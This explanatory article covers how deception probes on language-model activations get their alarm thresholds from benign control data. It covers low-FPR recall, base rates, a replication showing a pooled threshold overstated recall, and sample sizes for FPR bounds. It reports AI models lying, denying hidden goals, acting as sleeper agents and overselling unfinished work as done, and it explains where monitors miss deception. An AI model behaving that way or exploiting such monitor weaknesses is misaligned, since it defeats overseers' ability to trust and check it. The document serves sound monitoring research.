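# Setting detection thresholds on benign data and estimating very low false-positive rates

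## Why a detector's threshold is set on benign data

A deception probe is a small classifier that checks a language model's activations for signs of lying or misleading. Activations are the numbers the model computes at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The probe takes some of these numbers and returns a score, where higher means more suspicious. Most probes are linear, which means the score is a weighted sum w·h plus a constant, where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The result is usually squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, which makes it attractive for monitoring large volumes of traffic.

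A detector's score raises an alarm only if it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. In *AgentDecept*, for example, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning an Amazon purchase. They replayed each agent's transcript through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, took the activations at layer 27, scored every token of the agent's own text, and used the highest token score as the score for the whole run. Training does not show where to set the threshold, even if 0.5 seems natural, because training sets are often half deceptive by design and real traffic has a very different mix. The set of 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) released with *Telling FIBS* is one such half-deceptive set. The common practice is to score a sample of ordinary benign responses, called a control set, and set the threshold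 at a high percentile of their scores, so that only about 1% of them would raise an alarm.

### Four measures on a small example

The scores below are invented.

| Responses | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 10 benign | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.81 |
| 4 deceptive | 0.35, 0.60, 0.74, 0.90 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items, in a named population, that raise an alarm. With a threshold of 0.50, two of the ten benign scores are above the threshold, so the FPR is 20%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of true cases that raise an alarm, which here is three of the four deceptive responses, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Three of the five alarms come from deceptive responses, so precision is 60%. A threshold of 0.85 would remove both false alarms but miss three of the four deceptive responses.

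AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves through every possible value. The area under it equals the probability that a random deceptive response scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. The table has 40 pairs of one deceptive and one benign response. The deceptive score of 0.35 exceeds seven benign scores, 0.60 and 0.74 exceed nine each, and 0.90 exceeds all ten, so the AUROC is 35/40, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

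Unlike FPR, recall and AUROC, precision depends on how many items of each kind there are. If there were 1,000 benign responses with the same spread of scores, a threshold of 0.50 would produce 200 false alarms and the same three true ones. Precision would drop from 60% to 1.5%, while the other three metrics would stay the same.

### What benign scores can settle

The FPR calculation used only the top row of the table, so the FPR at a threshold of 0.50 would still be 20% if the four deceptive scores were different. This is the main technical reason for setting thresholds on benign data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) sets its monitors' thresholds on benign transcripts alone, and points out that this fixes the false-alarm rate however common or rare misuse is. Setting thresholds this way also matches how operators choose a working point, since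 the number of reviewers limits how much benign traffic can go to review. Benign scores alone can also rule out a detector. One of the paper's monitors gave the maximum score to about a quarter of benign transcripts, so no threshold that flagged anything could keep its FPR under the paper's 10% limit.

Setting a threshold on benign data does not guarantee any minimum recall. If the four deceptive responses had scored 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, the threshold of 0.50 would have the same FPR as before but would catch none of them.

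A threshold keeps its FPR only on benign traffic that resembles the control set. The nominal FPR is the rate the threshold was set to give, and the realised FPR is the rate it gives on new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds for a nominal FPR of 10% on AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent retrieves. On fresh cases, the realised FPR was 18.7% for a monitor that read activations and 20.0% for one that combined activations with the visible text. Gao calculates that a gap as large as the activation monitor's would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the old and new cases came from the same distribution.

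It would be better to choose a threshold with both rows of the table in hand. For strategic deception the second row is mostly missing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the term for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label that way, and they give three reasons:

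- A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.
- A model may be playing a part. One widely used test casts it as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its own ramrod posture, which suggests that it took the prompt for a piece of fiction.
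- A prompt can change what a model believes. Told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to that identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues doubt it was lying.

Researchers have partly worked around this by choosing a target that is easier to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Even these take effort to collect because, they write, "models rarely spontaneously deceive". About three quarters of their transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, and they describe the collection as largely artificial. Zhang and colleagues also leave intent aside and count reports that materially mislead the user. They tested nine recent models under deliberate pressure, and the share of judged runs with such reports ranged from none (Claude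 Opus 5) to 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Most of these reports made outright false claims. Concealment and evasive wording were rarer, so the team had a language model write extra training examples of them.

Measured recall is usually recall on a stand-in for real strategic deception, and nobody can yet check how well it predicts recall on the real thing. Benign responses have far less of this problem. A recipe for lentil soup doesn't raise the dispute over lying that the President's guard does. Any deployed model also produces millions of benign responses, and it takes a great many of them to establish a low false-positive rate.

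### Why the rate has to be so low

When deceptive conversations are rare, a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) largely determines what reviewers see. On a service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, 100 of them deceptive, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% FPR flags 90 deceptive conversations and about 10,000 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are deceptive.

| FPR | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
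|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

At a 1% FPR, a reviewer opens more than a hundred innocent conversations for each deceptive one. Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 100 deceptive conversations at the same FPR would only raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. The table's assumption of 90% recall at every FPR is also optimistic, since lowering the FPR means raising the threshold, which can only reduce recall.

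Bayes' theorem gives the general relation. With π for the base rate, the share of all items that are true cases, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, computes precision in a form equivalent to

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is tiny, the second term of the denominator swamps the first unless the FPR is tiny as well.

Computer security researchers met this problem long before language models existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 means that only about two thirds of alarms are genuine. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share to 58%, while keeping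 recall perfect but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system, and expected a security officer faced with mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all.

All of this depends on the base rate, which for deception is a guess. The figure of 100 in a million is made up, and it is far too low for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real transcripts, found severe overselling of success, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of sessions. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% FPR would have a precision of 62%, which many teams could accept. But overselling is much broader than strategic deception, and a threshold that works for overselling could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if they were looking for strategic deception. *Evaluating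 Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and stating which were assumed. It adds that the tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers, since more can be justified when an alarm prompts a phone call before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

### Why AUROC cannot stand in for a low-FPR figure

Papers on probes often lead with AUROC, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still fail at low false-positive rates. The part of the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and 1% covers one hundredth of its width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing at any FPR up to 1%, and everything beyond it, would have an AUROC of 0.99. On the service described above, it would catch nothing at any threshold that produced few enough false positives for the reviewers to check.

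Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make this argument about privacy attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They note that AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, and that more than half of the score comes from rates above 50%, where no practical attack would operate. One simple attack they examined was right 60% of the time on a balanced sample, but it identified no members at an FPR of 0.1% and did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. They recommend reporting recall at a fixed low FPR rather than precision, because precision depends on how common members are in the population.

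Deception probes show the same gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for false claims that has an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were only 37 such runs, so each one changes recall by nearly three percentage points, and the FPR is measured on single neutral turns while recall is measured on whole runs. Even so, recall varied greatly across this small range of FPRs, which can't be seen from the AUROC alone.

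Gao reports a starker case from AgentDojo, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set for a 5% FPR. Part of that gap may arise because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts, while detections were counted over cases of ten attempts each. The test also had two fewer positive cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance. AUROC and recall at a fixed FPR can also move in opposite directions. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, Gao changed the training objective to reward only performance at FPRs up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, obtained after the test data had been seen, and a version aimed at 5% lost recall, so it doesn't establish the change as a reliable way to improve recall.

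The advice reached alignment research through *PSA*, a forum post whose author had worked on differential privacy, the study of how to limit what data releases reveal about individuals. The post asks anyone presenting a classifier for misalignment to report recall at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. It was prompted by an Anthropic blog post on detecting sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The classifiers there had AUROCs of about 97% to 99%, too close together to compare. The graphs zoomed in on FPRs below 5%, but a reader could estimate recall only at 1%, not at 0.1%. Low FPRs matter in both privacy research and monitoring, but for different reasons. In privacy, confidently exposing a few people is already a breach, whereas a monitor needs a low FPR because benign traffic far outnumbers the rest.

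Logarithmic axes make the low-FPR corner of the curve visible. They give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%, whereas an ordinary plot squeezes everything below 1% into a thin strip at the left edge. Carlini and colleagues want the whole curve printed even when a paper quotes recall at a single FPR. They are right to, because the detector with higher recall at 0.1% can have lower recall at 1%. The left end of the plot is only as reliable as the benign sample behind it. With 300 benign responses, one false alarm is a rate of 0.33%, so no observation would support a point drawn at 0.1%.

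## The percentile rule in deception-probe studies

Deception-probe papers usually report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with the threshold set at the 99th percentile of the benign scores. The result depends heavily on which scores are used to compute that percentile. In one replication, changing only those scores cut a well-known probe's recall from 96% to 73.2%.

### The procedure step by step

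Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran the procedure on 31 open-weight language models. The three work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. One of their detectors follows a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the starting point for much of the later work. With that probe, the steps are:

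1. Train the probe and freeze it. The training data are pairs of short texts in which the model states the same fact, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. The classifier learns to tell the two apart from the activations at one layer, and after that its weights stay fixed.
2. Collect benign responses. Cooney and colleagues use completions for Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions.
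3. Score the tokens of the model's own text in each benign response.
4. Average the token scores, so that each response has one score.
5. Sort the response scores and take the 99th percentile. With 1,000 responses it falls between the tenth- and eleventh-largest scores, so ten responses lie above it.
6. Score the deceptive responses in exactly the same way. The share above the threshold is the recall.

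*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) gives the standard wording of the training instructions. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers write the factual statement into the model's reply themselves and drop its last five tokens, so the probe works on "The blue whale is the..." without the later "largest" or "smallest". Since the two texts differ only in the instruction, the probe should learn to detect an intention to deceive rather than the falsity of a particular fact.

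Freezing matters because a threshold is a number on one probe's scale. Retraining the probe, or moving it to another layer or model, changes the scale, so the old threshold no longer corresponds to a known FPR. Cooney and colleagues train a separate probe for every model they test, including each fine-tuned copy. They choose the layer, classifier type and settings using about 3,000 honest and lying answers kept separate from the final test. Deceptive examples therefore affect the choice of probe, but the threshold is set using only benign responses.

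*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) probes AI agents for signs that they are about to leak something. For one of its models, it set the threshold before collecting the test episodes, so the results could not influence the choice. That threshold was also looser than usual because it targeted alarms on about 5% of control calls.

Control responses need the same treatment as the responses under test. Cooney and colleagues also built a "did-you-lie" probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. To set this probe's threshold, they asked the model the same question after every Alpaca completion. Without the question, they would have set the threshold using scores on ordinary text, which may be higher or lower than scores on a yes-or-no answer.

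The rule works for any detector that returns a score. Cooney and colleagues apply it to an older method that asks a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the pattern of its answers. The original researchers had found no effective way to set a threshold for this method. The only exception is the fourth detector, a language model that reads the other model's reasoning and grades, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the other model lied. Cooney and colleagues count a grade of 8 or more as a lie, a cutoff they chose by judgement. This detector has no nominal FPR, so its recall and the probes' recall may have been measured at different FPRs.

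Some papers use the same control data for a milder adjustment. Natarajan and colleagues subtract the median Alpaca score from each probe's scores before plotting them, which places a typical benign response at zero. This makes plots from different probes easier to compare, but it can't replace a percentile, because false alarms come from the top 1% of scores, which can differ greatly between two probes with the same median.

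### From token scores to a response score

A 200-token response gives 200 scores, which can be combined by, for example, averaging them or taking the maximum. If a short lie makes ten tokens score 3 and the other 190 score 0, the average is 0.15, which could easily fall below the threshold, while the maximum is 3. However, longer benign responses are more likely to have a high maximum. If each benign token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding some value, a 100-token response will exceed it about 1% of the time and a 1,000-token response about 9.5% of the time. A threshold set on the maximum scores of short control responses will therefore flag too many long ones.

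Cooney and colleagues average the probe's scores over the message they are checking, excluding any reasoning before it. Zhang and colleagues use the maximum, which suits their agents better because a false claim may occupy one sentence in a run that averages 16 turns. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, avoids combining scores by scoring only the last token of each response, reasoning that by then the model has fully committed to being honest or deceptive.

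Hollinsworth and colleagues use a more elaborate score to monitor agents. After each tool call, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "Yes." and score it, then do the same with "No." and take the difference. Anything about the context that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out. This should make one threshold usable across more contexts, but on long episodes the general question still produced false positives, and the team had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

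The effect of these choices depends on the metric. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, training facts, layers and tokens used (such as the first five or all but the last ten). The choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in AUROC on a Gemma model and 0.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. But they did not compare averages with maxima, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the result does not show how much the choice affects recall at a 1% FPR.

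### The 2025 study and its replication

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built three probes. One is trained on the pairs of honest and dishonest instructions described above. Another is trained on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The simplest uses the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?"

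Later papers cite the study for different figures. Kumar gives an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan and colleagues give AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, and add that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Cooney and colleagues give the headline result as a recall of at least 96% at a 1% FPR. These are separate claims despite the similar numbers, and only the recall figure depends on a threshold.

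Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method from its written description and could not reproduce the reported performance. They succeeded only after setting the threshold as the released code does, which they say appears to differ from the description. The described method averages the token scores within each control response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of those responses exceed it. The released code instead pools the token scores from all control responses and takes the 99th percentile. When the threshold was set on responses, as described, the probe's recall on deceptive responses in the Roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

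With the same probe and deceptive responses, recall can fall only if the threshold rises, so the pooled threshold was lower than the corrected one. It must therefore have flagged at least as many control responses as the corrected threshold, which flags 1%. The originally reported result probably combined 96% recall with a false-positive rate above the stated 1%. The replication doesn't give a per-response false-positive rate for the pooled threshold, so we don't know how far above 1% it was.

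The evidence for the correction is fairly strong, since copying the code's rule reproduced the reported figure and changing the rule removed it. However, the evidence comes from one appendix, which gives the corrected recall for only one dataset, without a margin of error. The appendix includes no reply from the original authors, although the paper's acknowledgements thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback.

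Even the corrected recall figure comes from role-play, which Smith and colleagues point out may not count as strategic deception. Recall could be higher or lower for a model that deceives on its own initiative.

### How pooling moves a threshold

The pooled 99th percentile is the score that 1% of benign tokens exceed. But the detector compares it with a response's average score, and the share of benign responses whose average exceeds it need not be 1%.

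Pooling tokens across responses can set the threshold too low, as an invented control set shows. Of 100 benign responses, 98 have 200 tokens that all score 0, and two have five tokens that all score 3. Only ten of the 19,610 pooled tokens score above 0, so the pooled 99th percentile is 0. Both short responses average 3 and raise an alarm, giving an FPR of 2%, twice the nominal rate. The 99th percentile of the 100 response averages is 3, which neither short response exceeds. A deceptive response that averages 1 would exceed the pooled threshold but not the per-response one, so pooling makes recall look better while producing more false alarms.

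In this example, each long response contributes 40 times as many tokens to the pool as a short one. The FPR can also differ from 1% when all responses have the same length. Suppose all 100 responses have 100 tokens, and two of them each contain ten tokens scoring 30, while every other token scores 0. Those two responses again average 3. Only 20 of the 10,000 tokens score above 0, so the pooled 99th percentile is 0. The two responses exceed it, and the FPR is 2%.

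Pooling can also make a threshold too strict. Averaging evens out the high and low tokens within a response, so response averages usually spread less widely than token scores. Suppose every response has 200 tokens, and each token's score is the sum of two parts, one shared by the whole response and one specific to that token. Let both parts follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of each other. Then:

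- Token scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the pooled 99th percentile is 2.33 × 1.41, or about 3.29.
- Response averages have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/200), which is barely above 1. Their 99th percentile is about 2.33.
- Only about 0.05% of response averages exceed 3.29.

A nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100 becomes an actual rate of about 1 in 2,000, so the detector misses deceptive responses that it could have caught without exceeding the nominal rate.

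Pooling lowered the threshold in the replication, although scores vary a good deal from token to token within a response, which might have led one to expect this second effect to dominate. Cooney and colleagues establish that the calibration rule accounts for the difference in recall, but not why pooling lowered the threshold. The cause could have been short responses with high scores, or brief spikes in a few responses of ordinary length. Telling these apart would require the lengths of the control responses and how high-scoring tokens cluster within them, and the appendix gives neither. Cooney and colleagues point instead to the more general problem that the original study had found its own threshold selection unstable.

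A simple way to check for this kind of error is to run the finished detector over the control responses, exactly as it will run on real ones, and count the alarms. With 1,000 control responses and a 1% target false-positive rate, there should be about ten alarms. A clearly different count shows that the threshold and the scores don't match. Passing this check doesn't show that the threshold will hold on new data.

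### Recall near the top of the benign scores

Recall is sensitive to small changes in FPR even when the percentile is computed correctly. For example, the recall of Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims tripled between FPRs of 1% and 2%. The table compares this probe with their combined detector, which raises an alarm when any of three probes (for false claims, concealment and evasive wording) crosses its own threshold. The middle column gives the calculated recall of a detector with the same AUROC of 0.979 if benign and deceptive scores followed bell curves of equal width.

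| FPR on neutral turns | False-claim probe, 37 deceptive runs | Bell-curve calculation | Combined detector, 39 deceptive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 runs) | 71% | 17.9% (7 runs) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 runs) | 79% | 35.9% (14 runs) |
| 5% | 100% (37 runs) | 89% | 74.4% (29 runs) |

The actual recall rises much more steeply than the calculated recall. Of the 37 deceptive runs, 30 scored between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the neutral turns, so a slight shift in the threshold within that range gains or loses a large share of them. Part of the mismatch may come from counting false alarms per turn rather than per run.

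Adding probes did not help in this test. At a 2% FPR, the combined detector caught 14 deceptive runs, while the false-claim probe alone had caught 21, even though the combined detector had two more to find. This is probably because the 2% limit applied to the three probes together. If each probe flags 2% of neutral turns and they flag different ones, the combined rate is 6%, and bringing it back to 2% means raising at least one threshold. Nearly all the deceptive runs here involved false claims, so the other two probes added false alarms but had few deceptive runs to find.

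The choice of layer also matters. Cooney and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw large variations in recall after small changes such as reading a different layer. This is compatible with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that layer explains only 2.7% of the variance in AUROC on the Gemma model and 5.8% on Llama 3.3 70B, partly because those figures are shares of the total variance. The wording of the training prompts explained about 70% of that variance on both models, so any other factor looks small by comparison. The Gemma comparison also covered only three layers.

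The main reason is that a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in recall at a low FPR. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts recall from 83% to 72% at a 1% FPR and from 58% to 43% at a 0.1% FPR. With real scores, recall can change even more for the same change in AUROC, as it does on the agent transcripts.

A high AUROC can therefore be little help in choosing a layer. Kumar trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models and repeatedly resampled the data to see which layer came out best. In the largest, which has 62 layers, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61. The probe at the chosen layer had an AUROC of almost exactly 1, so AUROC could hardly distinguish it from the probes at neighbouring layers. The experiment doesn't show how recall at a strict threshold varied across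 those layers.

Automatic rules for choosing a layer can also fail badly. Von Klinski and colleagues normally used the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For two of the 2025 study's probes, this rule would have chosen layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. They considered these implausibly early and instead used layers 22 and 36, which performed best on a set of deceptive role-plays. They say this gives the two probes an advantage and is consistent with the original study's procedure. Because deceptive role-plays were used to choose the layers, recall on similar role-plays is a less independent test of these probes. A paper that reports recall at a 1% FPR would be more convincing if it also gave recall for neighbouring layers.

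### The same rule on other models and other lies

Recall can vary widely from model to model under the same percentile rule. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest responses that raise no alarm. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives recall minus FPR on the test data. For their first test, they instructed models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. They used the same training recipe and 1% rule for every model, but recall minus FPR for their copy of the 2025 probe ranged from 28 percentage points on Qwen3-4B, a small model, to 90 on GLM-4.7.

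They also trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and deny it when asked. On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy dropped from 0.85 to 0.52, which is barely better than chance and means recall exceeded FPR by only 4 percentage points. But its median AUROC, which dropped from 0.91 to 0.75, was still well above chance. The did-you-lie probe had the same median AUROC on these models, but its balanced accuracy was 0.65, a gap of 30 points between recall and FPR.

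A strict threshold could account for most of the first probe's poor result. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has a recall of only 8.5% at a true FPR of 1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best possible threshold on the same scores would give 0.68. A threshold with exactly the intended FPR would therefore have done about as badly as the Alpaca threshold, so the probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 doesn't show that the Alpaca threshold was in the wrong place. The did-you-lie probe's 0.65 is more surprising. Either its realised FPR on the honest answers was well above 1%, or its scores didn't follow equal-width bell curves. Since the two probes ranked answers equally well, balanced accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

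Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reported much better results in what they describe as the same setting. They trained two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their strongest probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the false denials at an FPR of 3%. Most of the improvement must come from the probe, because no choice of threshold can raise an AUROC. The recall figure is harder to compare with Cooney and colleagues' results, because the threshold was set on data from the same setting as the test, not on everyday instructions. An operator who doesn't know what a model might be hiding would not have such data.

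## How many benign samples bound a false-positive rate

A threshold that flags 1% of one control set may flag a larger or smaller share of later benign responses. To measure that share, an operator freezes the detector and its threshold, runs them on n new benign responses, and counts the alarms. The test can support a claim such as "the FPR is below 0.1%", but n limits how strong the claim can be. The usual calculations assume that the responses are independent draws from the population of interest. They need adjusting if the responses are correlated or were also used to choose the threshold.

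### The rule of three

Suppose a detector raises no alarms on 1,000 new benign responses. Its observed FPR is zero, but a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would also raise no alarms about 37% of the time. With a true FPR of 1%, this would happen about four times in 100,000. The result therefore makes 1% very implausible but leaves 0.1% plausible. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that would produce no alarms 5% of the time.

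If the FPR is p, one benign response avoids an alarm with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 1,000 clean responses, the exact limit is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. Iyer (2015), in the NIST slides *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, considers the rule satisfactory from n = 30 upwards. The rule is cautious because it always overestimates the limit. With ten trials, for example, it gives 30% where the exact answer is 26%.

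The rule of three became popular in medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The 1983 article uses the hypothetical example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has a reaction. By the rule, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate. The exact limit is much older. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits it to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

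Solving the equation for n gives the number of benign items a detector must get through without a single alarm:

| FPR to rule out | Clean items for 95% confidence | Clean items for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that software testers would need about three billion runs without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a billion. Raising the confidence level takes much less extra data. Iyer gives multipliers of 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%, so going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many items.

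On the service with 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 deceptive ones, a precision of 90% required an FPR of 0.001%. To support a claim that a detector's FPR is that low, we need nearly 300,000 benign conversations with no alarms. The service produces that many in a few hours, but someone still has to establish that they are benign. Researchers have far fewer. Even the honest half of the 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues released would fall well short.

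### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level of an FPR limit from a clean test describes how the method performs over many tests. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, defines the confidence level through repeated experiments. The limit varies from one experiment to the next while the true rate stays fixed, and in at least 95% of experiments the limit is at or above the true rate. Once a particular limit has been calculated, it either is or isn't at or above the true rate, so the 95% is not the probability that the FPR is below that limit.

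The two readings give different results in this invented example. A team tests 100 detectors on 299 benign responses each. Ninety of the detectors have an FPR of 1%, and ten have an FPR of 0.1%. About 4.5 of the ninety and 7.4 of the ten will have clean tests, meaning no false alarms. A clean test of this size gives a 95% upper limit of 0.997%, which is too low for the detectors with an FPR of 1%. The limit is therefore wrong in only four or five of the 100 tests, as a 95% limit allows, but it is wrong in more than a third of the clean ones. A team that tries many detectors and publishes one with a clean test should therefore retest it on new data before quoting the limit.

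### When some items raise an alarm

The same reasoning works after one or more alarms. If k of the n items raised an alarm, the upper limit is the FPR at which k or fewer alarms would have a 5% chance. In symbols, it is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of n. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, and statistical software computes it directly. With k = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, so the rule of three is a special case.

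When the false-positive rate (FPR) p is small and the number of benign responses n is large, the number of false alarms closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of alarms, μ = n × p. A given number of observed alarms therefore gives the same upper limit on μ for any large test, and dividing that limit by n gives the limit on the FPR. The Particle Data Group lists one-sided 95% upper limits on μ of 3.00 after no alarms, 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two, 7.75 after three and 16.96 after ten. Three alarms in 10,000 benign responses give an observed rate of 0.03% and an upper limit of 7.75/10,000, or about 0.078%.

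When alarms are few, the upper confidence limit is well above the observed rate, so an observed rate below the target may not be enough to show that the detector meets it. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, tested a credit-card fraud detector with a threshold set for an FPR of 0.01%. Of 139,315 legitimate transactions not used to set the threshold, 13 raised an alarm, a rate of 0.0093%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.0148%, so the test does not rule out an FPR almost 50% above the target. To support 0.01% with that many transactions, the detector could have raised at most seven alarms.

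The textbook formula for a 95% interval, the observed rate q plus or minus 2 × √(q(1 − q)/n), is unreliable when a test produces few or no false alarms. With no alarms, it gives zero plus or minus zero, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximate methods can't handle a count of zero. With one alarm in 10,000 samples, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.03%, the same as the rule of three gives for no alarms, while the one-sided exact limit is 0.047%.

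### Two-sided intervals and Bayesian bounds

Software often reports an upper limit closer to 3.7/n after a test with no false alarms, because it computes a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at the top. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.025 gives an upper end of about 3.69/n, since ln 0.025 is about −3.69. With zero alarms, the lower end is zero, so the interval can't err on that side and the 2.5% allowed there is unused. *MEMSAD* (2026), which screens the stored memories of AI agents for planted text, reports an exact interval of 0 to 0.004 with 1,000 benign items. The two-sided calculation gives an upper limit of 0.0037, and the one-sided calculation gives 0.0030. To support an FPR of 0.1%, the two-sided interval requires 3,688 benign items with no false alarms, and the one-sided limit requires 2,995. Someone who only wants to know that the FPR is low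 enough can use the one-sided limit, provided they state that it is one-sided.

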